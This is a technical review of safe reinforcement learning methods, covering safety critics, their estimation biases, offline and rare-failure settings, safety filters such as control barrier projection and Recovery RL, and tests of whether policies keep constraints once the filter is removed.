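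$$1 - (1 - 0.106)^{20} \approx 0.89$$

The critic is right on average, but 89% of the time the filter finds a dangerous action that it will permit. Adding 0.05 to every score means a dangerous action passes only if its error is −0.10 or lower. This cuts the rate to about 12%, though the protection weakens as the filter searches more actions.

| Candidate actions | At least one passes, no bias | At least one passes, bias of 0.05 |
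|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 89% | 12% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 46% |

Independent errors are close to the worst case. Neural networks tend to make similar errors on similar actions. If all 20 errors were identical, the probability without a bias would be 11%, the same as for one action.

Adding 0.05 to every score is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0, so it also blocks safe actions. An action with a true risk of 0.02 would pass 77% of the time without the bias and 31% of the time with it. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares learned critics with the true safety value in a simple simulated system. A critic trained by SQRL's rule identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

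Training involves a similar search, because the policy moves towards actions with low predicted cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, describe the effect with an inequality. If $\varepsilon$ is an error with a mean of zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a'} \big(Q_C(s',a') + \varepsilon\big)\big] \le \min_{a'} Q_C(s',a')$$

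In the example, the lowest of the 20 scores averages about 0.025, although every action has a risk of 0.10. If the critic uses that low score as the training target for the previous step, the error spreads to earlier steps. Gao and colleagues looked for this bias in two standard methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, the second of which adjusts a penalty for violations. They compared the critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found that the critics in both methods consistently underestimated cost during training.

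### Conservative Safety Critics

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a critic that deliberately overestimates risk. Like SQRL, the method, CSC, needs only a yes-or-no failure signal, but its critic learns while the agent explores the task itself rather than in a separate pre-training phase.

#### The training loss

CSC adapts conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data that deliberately underestimates future reward. CSC reverses the sign, so that the critic overestimates future failure. The loss is

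$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim D}[Q_C(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_C(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

Here $D$ is the recorded experience, $\pi$ is the current policy and $y$ is the target from the safety Bellman equation. The last term is the usual squared error. The term in large brackets raises the scores of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions in $D$. The weight $\alpha$ controls the strength of this effect.

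If the critic could store a separate score for every state and action, the loss would be lowest at

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_D(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ is the share of recorded actions in state $s$ that were $a$. Suppose actions A and B each make up half of the records, but the policy now chooses A 70% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value in the experiments, A's score rises by 0.2 and B's falls by 0.2. Averaged over the policy's choices, the critic overestimates by 0.08. The extra caution therefore falls on actions that the policy has started to favour and the records cover thinly. But the overestimate holds only on average, so a filter that looks for low scores could still pick B, whose risk the critic now understates.

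#### The resampling rule

To act, the system draws an action from the policy and carries it out if its score is at most $\epsilon$. Otherwise it draws again. In practice it draws up to 100 candidates and takes the one with the lowest score, even if that score is above $\epsilon$. The threshold changes during training:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat{V}_C)$$

where $\chi$ is the designer's limit on the probability of failure per episode and $\hat{V}_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is only 0.0002. If the recent failure rate is above the limit, the threshold is negative. No accurate score can pass, and the agent always takes the lowest-scoring candidate. Choosing the lowest of 100 scores is itself a wide search. With the error size from the robot example and a true risk of 0.10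 for every candidate, the lowest score would average about zero.

#### The bound on failure

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of each new policy satisfies

$$V_C^{\text{new}} \le \chi - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \zeta + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C \sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The terms are:

- $\chi$, the designer's limit
- $\zeta$, the error in measuring the old policy's failure rate, which shrinks as the agent gathers more samples
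- $\Delta$, the critic's average overestimate, which lowers the bound
- $\delta$, a cap on how much one update may change the policy
- $\epsilon_C$, the largest difference, in any state, that one action from the new policy instead of the old one makes to expected failure

Small policy updates matter because the critic learned from the old policy's behaviour. If the overestimate is large enough to outweigh $\zeta$ and the last term, the new policy stays within the limit.

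With the experiments' settings of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and the paper's worst-case value of 2 for $\epsilon_C$, the last term of the bound is about 2,800, while the probability being bounded cannot exceed 1. The critic would have to overestimate by about 28 on average to cancel this term, but its scores also stop at 1. The bound helps identify what affects safety, but with these settings it does not certify any particular failure rate. The proof also assumes that every action passes the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the 100-draw limit breaks this condition early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, also notes that an imperfect critic weakens the guarantee and that CSC's policy updates require a lot of computation.

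#### Results and the effect of the limit

The study used five simulated environments:

| Task | What counted as failure |
|---|---|
| Steering a point through a maze | spending 25 time steps in traps |
| Steering a car through a similar maze | spending 25 time steps in traps |
| Pushing an upright block with a robot arm | the block topples |
| Pushing a block inside a marked area | the block leaves the area |
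| Walking with a four-legged robot | the robot falls |

Walking was so difficult that every method started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing. The comparison methods were an unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with a fixed penalty of 10 for failure, CPO, and a method that measured uncertainty by the disagreement among its 20 critics.

CSC reduced the rate of failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. CPO and the 20-critic method also got close to zero failures eventually, so CSC's main advantage was reaching that level sooner. Performance was nearly the same when $\alpha$, the strength of the overestimation term, was set to values from 0.05 to 5. In the car maze, adding 1,000 records labelled safe or unsafe before training reduced failures for every method, and CSC benefited most.

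Agents with stricter limits failed less often but learned the task more slowly. Even with the limit at zero, agents failed quite a few times early in training, when the critic was least accurate. Some failures are unavoidable when the critic starts without data. Average failures fell below the limit after about 500 episodes.

### The price of conservatism

Overestimating risk can slow learning as well as block safe actions. The policy improves by following the gradient of the critic's scores towards lower predicted cost. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that an upward bias often flattens this gradient, so learning can stall. This happens when the bias raises the scores of safe and dangerous actions towards the same high value. Adding a constant to every score would not have this effect, because it leaves the gradient unchanged.

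Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) concentrates the bias where the critic is uncertain and predicted cost is high. It measures uncertainty by asking how unusual an action is compared with others in the training batch:

$$u(s,a) = g^\top \Big(\sum_{i} g_i g_i^\top + \delta I\Big)^{-1} g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the critic's score for $(s,a)$ with respect to the critic's parameters, $g_i$ is the same gradient for example $i$ in the batch, and $\delta I$ is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. In the simplest case, where the same $g$ of length 1 appears $n$ times in the batch and all other gradients are orthogonal to it, $u$ is about $1/n$. The score of an action that appears 100 times therefore has about one hundredth the uncertainty of the score of an action that appears once.

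USC turns this into a weight, $\log(1+u)$, and doubles it when the predicted cost is above the batch average. The weight determines how strongly training raises the action's predicted cost relative to random actions in the same state. A refinement step then moves the predicted costs of the most uncertain examples towards those of similar but less uncertain examples.

Bethell and colleagues compared predicted costs with true costs in CarGoal2, a navigation task. The error in the slopes was 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic, 1.95 for a conservative one and 0.10 for USC. This supports their argument about flattened slopes, although the conservative critic was best at separating safe areas from unsafe ones. The table shows average reward and cost per episode on all six tasks.

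| Task | Cost limit | Ordinary critic: reward / cost | Conservative critic: reward / cost | USC: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
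| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

USC had a lower cost than the conservative critic on five tasks and a higher reward on four, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation between episodes or runs. USC met the cost limit on only two tasks. The conservative critic had a higher cost than the ordinary one on four tasks, so an upward bias did not reliably make the agent safer. The paper's headline reduction of about 40% in violations matches the result on CarButton1, which compares USC with an agent that has no safety critic.

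Gao and colleagues also apply the bias selectively, using a memory of earlier unsafe states. Their method, MICE, compares each new state with the ten most similar states in the memory and adds an extra cost if the new state is close to them. If the critic's estimates rise too far above the costs the agent actually incurs, MICE reduces the extra cost. In their tests, the estimates came close to the true values, and violations fell without a loss of reward compared with other methods.

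Adding a constant to the cost instead lowered reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Extra caution therefore seems to help mainly when it is applied in the right places.

### Learning from recorded data alone

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. This avoids accidents during training, but it also removes the usual way of correcting an underestimated risk. When an online agent takes a dangerous action, the critic learns from the outcome, whereas an offline policy can keep moving towards the same action without ever testing it.

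To allow for errors in the cost critic, *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng et al., 2025) trains several critics and uses a cautious upper estimate of their predictions. Fewer policies then count as meeting the cost limit, so the best acceptable policy may achieve less reward.

Zhu, Ying and Wei's *Divide and Conquer* presents SEVPO, a method that treats safe and unsafe states differently. SEVPO uses conservative cost estimates to identify safe states, where it seeks high reward within the constraint. In all other states, it ignores reward and looks for the lowest-cost way out. The agent therefore doesn't have to meet the cost limit in states where that may be impossible. Correct classification matters because the agent will seek reward in any unsafe state misclassified as safe. Zhu and colleagues report that SEVPO outperformed earlier offline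 methods on datasets of varying quality. They also used it to train a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot for changing environments from offline data alone.

### When failures are rare

A critic can't learn about a danger that never appears in its data. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example with two actions and a cost limit of zero. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The training data contain no example of the unsafe event, so the learned model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The agent chooses the unsafe action and violates the limit. The system detects the violation and raises the penalty $\beta$, but the unsafe action's predicted value stays at $1 - \beta \times 0 = 1$. The agent keeps choosing it until the cost model learns from the violations.

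Even when the data do contain failures, most steps may have a cost of zero. If a robot fails at step 10, only that step has a non-zero cost, although the mistake may have come much earlier. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) describes how to spread the cost over the whole run. For example, a cost of 1 at step 10 might become a cost of 0.1 at each of the ten steps. The total is unchanged, so the same policies meet the limit and the same one is best, but the critic has a more informative target at each step.

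As a policy improves, it produces fewer violations, which can worsen the shortage of unsafe examples to learn from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) therefore stores safe and unsafe states separately, so that training can continue to draw on both. It also trains several critics and combines them using conditional value at risk, which averages only the most pessimistic part of their predictions.

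Methods that compare several critics assume that the critics will disagree when they are unreliable, but critics that learn from nearly identical labels can agree and still be wrong. *COP-Q* (2026) gives an example with a method that relies on the spread between critics' safety estimates. With a safety signal that recorded only whether a simulated robot was still upright, instead of a more detailed one, the estimates barely differed. The method lost its safety advantage over an ordinary pair of critics, and its training became unstable on two of the robots.

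Rare failures may also be unusually severe, and the average cost doesn't show them. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) model the extreme end of the cost distribution instead of constraining only its mean. They report fewer violations during training than with comparison methods.

### Unfamiliar states and changed dynamics

A critic that is accurate in training may become unreliable when its surroundings change. Shithil and Liu (2026) tested this in *SEVI* with two simulated tasks and a real robot arm that inserted a USB connector. They changed the real robot's surroundings by adding distracting objects and rearranging the cables. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe runs that the critic detects and the share of safe runs that it clears. Guessing would score 0.5.

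| Task | SQRL-style critic: familiar / changed | SEVI critic: familiar / changed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a block from a stack | 0.85 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.80 |
| Moving a nut onto a peg | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.75 / 0.65 |
| Inserting a USB connector | 0.70 / 0.58 | 0.84 / 0.74 |

SEVI's critic predicts risk and also estimates how well its training data support the prediction. For each action, the network outputs four numbers. One, $m$, determines the predicted risk, and the others give the uncertainty:

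$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

The number $\nu$ represents the amount of evidence behind the prediction, so multiplying it by ten divides the uncertainty by ten if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Training penalises the network for assigning strong evidence to wrong predictions. If either the risk or the uncertainty is too high, a backup policy takes over. One network produces all four numbers, which is faster than running several critics.

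On the real robot, SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour training session, compared with 35 for the SQRL-style critic, and its final success rate was 83% rather than 68%. Both systems used the same backup policy. SEVI had 32 unsafe events when it relied only on predicted risk, so most of the improvement came from the uncertainty check. Under changed conditions, SEVI detected only 57% of unsafe runs on the real robot, and Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee.

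Uncertainty can also guide exploration. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains several networks to predict how the environment will respond to each action. The agent must avoid regions where the networks disagree, just as it must avoid failures. As it explores the permitted area, the new data make the predictions more certain and the area grows. Unlike a constant bias, this caution decreases as evidence accumulates. On a simulated walking robot and a cart that balances a pole, the method reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods. The protection still depends on the predictions being accurate where the networks agree.

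Sometimes the dynamics change even though the states look familiar. In diabetes treatment, two patients with the same glucose reading may respond differently to the same dose of insulin. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated patients. Policies that met their constraints on the training patients frequently violated safety requirements on new ones, across diabetes types and age groups.

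Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that predicts each patient's glucose, adapting the prediction to the patient's recent history. For two of the stronger algorithms, this increased the time that glucose stayed in the target range by 13% to 14%, without retraining the policy. Low blood sugar begins at 70 mg/dL, but the filter sets its lower safety limit at 80 to allow for prediction errors. Close to this limit, small amounts of noise made the filter repeatedly recommend unnecessary corrections. They therefore switched off the predictive check between 60 and 80 and left those decisions to the original policy. Below 60, a fixed rule gives the patient carbohydrates and blocks insulin.

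## Acting on a warning: blocking, correcting and recovering

A safety critic only outputs a number, so the system also needs a rule for what to do when the predicted risk is too high. A safety filter applies such a rule by blocking, replacing or correcting the policy's proposed action before the system carries it out, as the glucose filter did when it stopped insulin at low readings. A filter also affects what the policy learns, because it shields the policy from the results of its worst proposals. The policy may learn to stop making them, or it may keep making them and rely on the filter.

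### Replacing, recovering and projecting

Any response to a warning has to come before failure becomes unavoidable. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, give the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h towards a kerb. The car has many ways to stay safe when it is 1 km away, but at 1 m even full braking can't prevent the collision. They call the second state irrecoverable, although the car has not yet hit anything.

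One response is to replace the proposed action. Sue and colleagues train a second policy purely for safety, alongside the task policy. If the proposed action's safety value is above a threshold, the system carries it out. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest safety value. SQRL's mask instead searches the task policy's own candidates for another acceptable action.

One safety filter uses a penalty of $1/(\gamma^t(1-\gamma))$ for entering the unsafe region at step $t$. The penalty grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so distant dangers still count. With an exact critic, a value of zero then separates safe states from irrecoverable ones. A learned critic places this boundary less precisely, so the threshold needs tuning. In a simulated driving task where the shortest route crossed a forbidden area, the tuned threshold was about 67. With that setting, the filter had the highest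 average return of the methods with no violations.

A second response is to hand control to a recovery policy, which steers the system until the predicted risk is low again. This overlaps with replacement, since a filter that keeps choosing the safest action is in effect running a recovery policy.

The third response is projection, which moves the proposed action to the nearest one judged safe. If $a_\pi$ is the proposal and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions judged safe in state $s$, the filter solves

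$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \|a - a_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

Suppose a robot is 2 m from a wall, and its speed towards the wall in metres per second may not exceed its distance in metres. The policy proposes moving at 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it. Projection reduces the speed towards the wall to 2 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. Replacing the proposed action with the safest one might send the robot straight back the way it came.

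The speed rule in this example comes from a control barrier function. This is a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and for which every state offers an action satisfying

$$\dot{h}(s,a) \ge -\alpha\, h(s)$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the safety margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $h$ is the distance to the wall and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the condition is the same as the speed rule. The robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 2 m away but only up to 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m away, so it never reaches the wall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also describes a version for systems that act in separate time steps, where the margin after each step must be at least a fixed fraction of the margin before it. With a fraction of 0.9, a margin of 2 m can shrink to 1.8 m and then to 1.62 m.

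When the condition is linear in the action, as it is here, the projection has an exact formula:

$$a^* = a_\pi + \frac{[\,b - n^\top a_\pi\,]_+}{\|n\|^2}\; n$$

The vector $n$ is the direction in which the margin grows fastest, $b$ is $-\alpha h(s)$, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero. For the robot, $n = (-1, 0)$, $b = -2$ and $n^\top a_\pi = -3$. The bracket equals 1, so the formula reduces the speed towards the wall by 1 m/s. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to avoid solving an optimisation problem at every step of training.

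### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, give the task and the safety requirement to separate policies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores the constraint. The recovery policy minimises the risk $Q_{\text{risk}}$ predicted by a safety critic of the same form as SQRL's. At each step, the system acts as follows:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \epsilon \\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

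The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded data that contain violations. The researchers caused these violations deliberately, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. For the experiment on a physical robot, they recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of them with violations. The agent then starts the task, and all three networks keep learning from its experience.

During the task, the critic evaluates the two policies acting together, so it can permit a path that would be dangerous only if the task policy acted alone. SQRL's critic was meant to evaluate the masked policy in much the same way.

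When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the system trains the task policy on the action it proposed, not the one the robot executed. Suppose the task policy proposes driving forwards, but the recovery policy reverses and the robot ends up further from its goal. The system records this outcome under "forwards". The task policy can then learn that proposing "forwards" in this spot moves the robot backwards, as if the override were part of the environment. When the researchers recorded the executed action instead, the agent rarely completed its task, because the task policy never learned what its own proposals led to.

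#### Results and remaining violations

The study used six simulated tasks. Four were navigation tasks, one of which used camera images, and two required a gripper to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours. The study compared Recovery RL with methods including SQRL and four others that combine reward and safety in a single objective or reward. The main measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each. On this measure, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation.

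Recovery RL did 3 times better on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to guide the tip of its arm past obstacles using camera images. That experiment had only two comparison methods and three runs of each. The ratio is sensitive to small numbers of violations. A method with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, while one with 99 successes and 99 violations scores 1. The other methods often completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL, so its advantage came mostly from fewer violations.

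Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. One followed the critic's gradient towards lower risk, and the other learned to predict the robot's movements and planned several steps ahead. Both did well in navigation, but only the planning version clearly beat earlier methods in the block tasks. The researchers suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic. Training on recorded violations was essential, although in one block task 1,000 recorded steps worked well instead of the standard 20,000.

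The study also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened.

| Task | Gradient-based recovery | Planned recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Pulling out a block | 95% | 98% |
| Pulling out a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Physical robot | 0% | not tested |

In the ordinary block task, the critic nearly always gave a warning, but the warning came too late or the recovery policy couldn't use it. On the physical robot, the critic gave no warning, so a better recovery policy would not have helped. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a system with good warnings and poor recovery could call a human supervisor, but this would work only if the warning left the supervisor enough time to respond.

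### Small corrections from a learned critic

A full handover interrupts the task, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* uses projection instead. Its critic predicts whether a four-legged robot will stay upright for a set number of future steps. The filter applies the step-by-step barrier condition to this prediction, so predicted safety may not fall too quickly. Nobody has to write a barrier function by hand, because the critic's own gradient supplies the direction $n$:

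$$a^* = a_\pi + \frac{[\,b - n^\top a_\pi\,]_+}{\|n\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\; n$$

The new term contains $\sigma$, the disagreement among several critics, and a constant $\lambda$, which the study sets to 1,000. More disagreement makes the correction smaller, but with $\sigma = 0.1$ the term is only 0.00001, so it matters only where the critic's slope is nearly zero. There, the original formula would divide by nearly zero and produce an enormous action. The filter's caution under uncertainty comes from using the more pessimistic critics, not from this term.

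The formula uses a linear approximation of the critic around the proposed action, which becomes less accurate as the correction grows. Training therefore also pulls the policy's proposed actions towards the filtered ones.

In tests on a simulated Unitree Go2 robot with random errors in its actions and sudden pushes, the method succeeded more often on flat and uneven ground than a standard policy and a policy with a filter based on a learned barrier function. A prediction horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to be too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, so the filter intervened too often.

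The study also compared the critic with a fall predictor modelled on an earlier system called SafeFall. The critic gave about 30 steps of warning on flat ground, against the predictor's 12, and 25 on uneven ground, against 17. In the last five steps of an episode, the critic missed fewer failures (8% against 17% on flat ground) but raised more false alarms (7% against 2%). False alarms are less disruptive here than in Recovery RL, because they lead to a small correction rather than a complete change of controller.

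### Judging a whole manoeuvre

An action can be safe in itself and still begin a dangerous manoeuvre. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car accelerating towards a green light. If the light turns red, the car may have too little room to stop. The method therefore assesses options, which are behaviours lasting several steps, such as driving to the next junction. The agent chooses an option and follows it to the end.

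A set of logical rules gives the probability that each single step is safe. The safety of the option is the expected product of these probabilities:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $o$ is the option and $T$ is the number of steps it lasts. An option with ten steps, each 98% safe, is about 82% safe overall. A critic learns this value from experience, without a model of the environment. The critic needs no discount because every option ends within a fixed number of steps, so the calculation always terminates. The value also doesn't depend on how the agent chooses between options, so the critic can be trained on data from any policy for choosing them.

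The filter then multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by the option's safety, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\Pi^+(o \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, o)\,\Pi(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, o')\,\Pi(o' \mid s)}$$

If the policy is equally likely to choose two options with safety values of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent takes the safer one 90% of the time. But a strong preference can outweigh the warning. If the policy chooses the dangerous option 99% of the time, the filtered policy still chooses it about 92% of the time. If both options are equally dangerous, their probabilities don't change. Unlike a mask with a threshold, the method reduces the chance of a dangerous choice without setting a maximum risk.

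Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous movement, so it could not always stop or turn in time. Option shielding led to 98% fewer violations during training than a filter that judged single steps when the critic had trained beforehand, and 75% fewer when the critic learned during the task. On a larger map that required a long detour, the agent with the single-step filter had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Option shielding with a critic trained beforehand solved the task with almost no violations.

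The tests assumed correct safety rules and noise-free sensors, and people supplied the options in advance. The options all ended at junctions, which suited the city maps. In settings without natural stopping points, designers might find it harder to choose behaviours worth judging as a whole.

### What the policy learns while a filter corrects it

If the robot near the wall may move towards it at no more than 2 m/s, the filter reduces proposals of 3, 5 and 10 m/s to 2 m/s, so they all lead to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. It can leave the policy with no indication of how to improve, for reasons that depend on where the designer places the filter in the training calculation.

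If the filter counts as part of the environment, the critic evaluates the policy's proposals. An exact reward critic gives proposals of 3, 5 and 10 m/s the same value because they have the same results. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the critic's slope, which is zero here, so a policy that proposes 5 m/s gets no signal to slow down, even if the best speed is 1 m/s.

If the filter counts as part of the policy, the critic evaluates only the executed actions. Its slope at 2 m/s may correctly indicate that a lower speed would be better. But to adjust the policy, the algorithm has to multiply this slope by the filter's own derivative. For a proposed speed $v$, the filter returns $\min(v, 2)$, and

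$$\frac{d}{dv}\min(v, 2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v < 2 \\ 0 & \text{if } v > 2 \end{cases}$$

The product is again zero for every proposal above 2 m/s. This affects learning only in the direction of the correction, so the policy can still learn to adjust its speed along the wall.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both arrangements, and show that the two give identical updates in some algorithms that use random policies and estimate only state values. For deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state, the arrangements differ in practice because a learned critic is imperfect. It may still have a useful slope where an exact critic would be flat, while the filter's derivative there is zero regardless of the critic's quality.

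One remedy is to penalise the distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a squared penalty, a proposal of 3 m/s incurs a penalty of 1 and a proposal of 5 m/s incurs a penalty of 9, so training again favours slowing down. When the filter is part of the environment, the designer can add the penalty to the reward. When the filter is part of the policy, the designer can add the penalty to the training loss or train a separate critic to predict future penalties. The table shows average returns for deterministic policies, where higher is better. The last two columns use the best remedy and penalty weight tested for each task.

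| Task | In the environment | In the policy | In the environment, with remedy | In the policy, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Balancing a quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigating past obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Placing the filter in the policy without a remedy was clearly worse than the alternative on three of the four tasks. Adding a remedy made it match or beat the alternative, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

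These returns don't measure how much the trained policy depends on its filter. In the quadrotor task, with the filter in the environment, the filter intervened about 194 times per episode. The penalty that gave the best return reduced this to 46. But in the navigation task, increasing the penalty weight from 0.5 to 2 raised interventions from 80 to 97 and lowered the return from −32.7 to −48.1. Penalizing reliance on the filter therefore doesn't always teach the policy to manage without it.

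If the filter never intervenes in an episode, the policy would have acted the same way without it. In evaluation, the energy policy with the filter in the environment needed no corrections at a penalty weight of 1 or 2, although its return fell from −16.1 to between −23.1 and −20.9.

### Removing the filter

A policy has internalised a constraint if it still obeys it after the critic or filter used in training is removed. Researchers can test this by training a policy with a filter, freezing it, and counting violations in the same situations with the filter on and off. A policy trained without any safety measures provides a baseline. If the policy trained with the filter commits at least as many violations as the baseline once the filter is off, the filter kept the system safe but the policy did not learn the constraint.

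Yang and colleagues carried out a version of this test with CBF-RL, which uses a barrier function in both a filter and a reward term during training. The filter corrects unsafe actions before the robot carries them out, and the reward term still penalises the policy for proposing them. The penalty grows as the proposed action breaks the barrier condition by more or lies further from the corrected action.

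The main comparison used a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The barrier function was the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, allowing for the agent's size. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
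| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

With the filter on, the first two policies have almost identical success rates. Without it, one policy's success rate falls by about 6 percentage points and the other's by 60. The policy trained with only the filter did even worse than the one trained with no safety measures, probably because the filter had prevented the collisions that the other policy learned from. Success rates measure violations only indirectly, since an agent can also fail by running out of time.

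The reward term seems to account for most of the internalised restraint. On its own it gave 91.9%, and adding the filter raised this by only 0.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 1,000 test environments. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning. It may also have made the policy more robust. With random disturbances added to the agent's motion, the policy trained with both parts scored 91.7% without its filter, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the reward term alone.

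Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran it without a filter in the real world. A camera located obstacles, and the robot changed its speed and direction to avoid them even when its commands would have caused a collision. It also climbed stairs with steps 0.3 m high, where a policy trained without the barrier function caught its feet and stumbled. These demonstrations lacked the large number of trials behind the navigation results. People also had to write the barrier functions in advance, one using the distance to an obstacle and the other using the distance between the foot and the next step.

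#### When violations return

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) found that agents trained with run time assurance, another name for a safety filter, sometimes became dependent on it, depending on the random seed. The study trained ten agents with different seeds in each configuration and evaluated them with and without the filter. It counted an agent as dependent if its return and success dropped significantly when the filter was off. Agents trained without the filter, but punished for unsafe behaviour, succeeded with the filter on or off.

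This agrees with part of the CBF-RL result. In both studies, policies trained with penalties and no filter stayed mostly safe on their own, while those trained with only a filter could come to depend on it. The reason seems to be whether an unsafe proposal affects the policy's training. If the filter turns every unsafe proposal into the same safe action and nothing else changes, training does little to steer the policy toward safe proposals. Adding a penalty for unsafe proposals trains the policy to avoid them.

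But the 2022 study also included agents trained with both a filter and punishment, and they too performed worse once the filter was off, so adding a penalty does not guarantee internalisation. The penalty's form and size probably matter, as the navigation results of Markgraf and colleagues suggest. Chance also affects the outcome, so a removal test on a single trained policy is weak evidence about the training method.

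The same reasoning suggests that Recovery RL's task policy would often be unsafe on its own. It learns what happens after the recovery policy takes over, but its training discourages handovers only when they reduce its reward. Thananjeyan and colleagues designed the two policies to work together and did not test the task policy alone.

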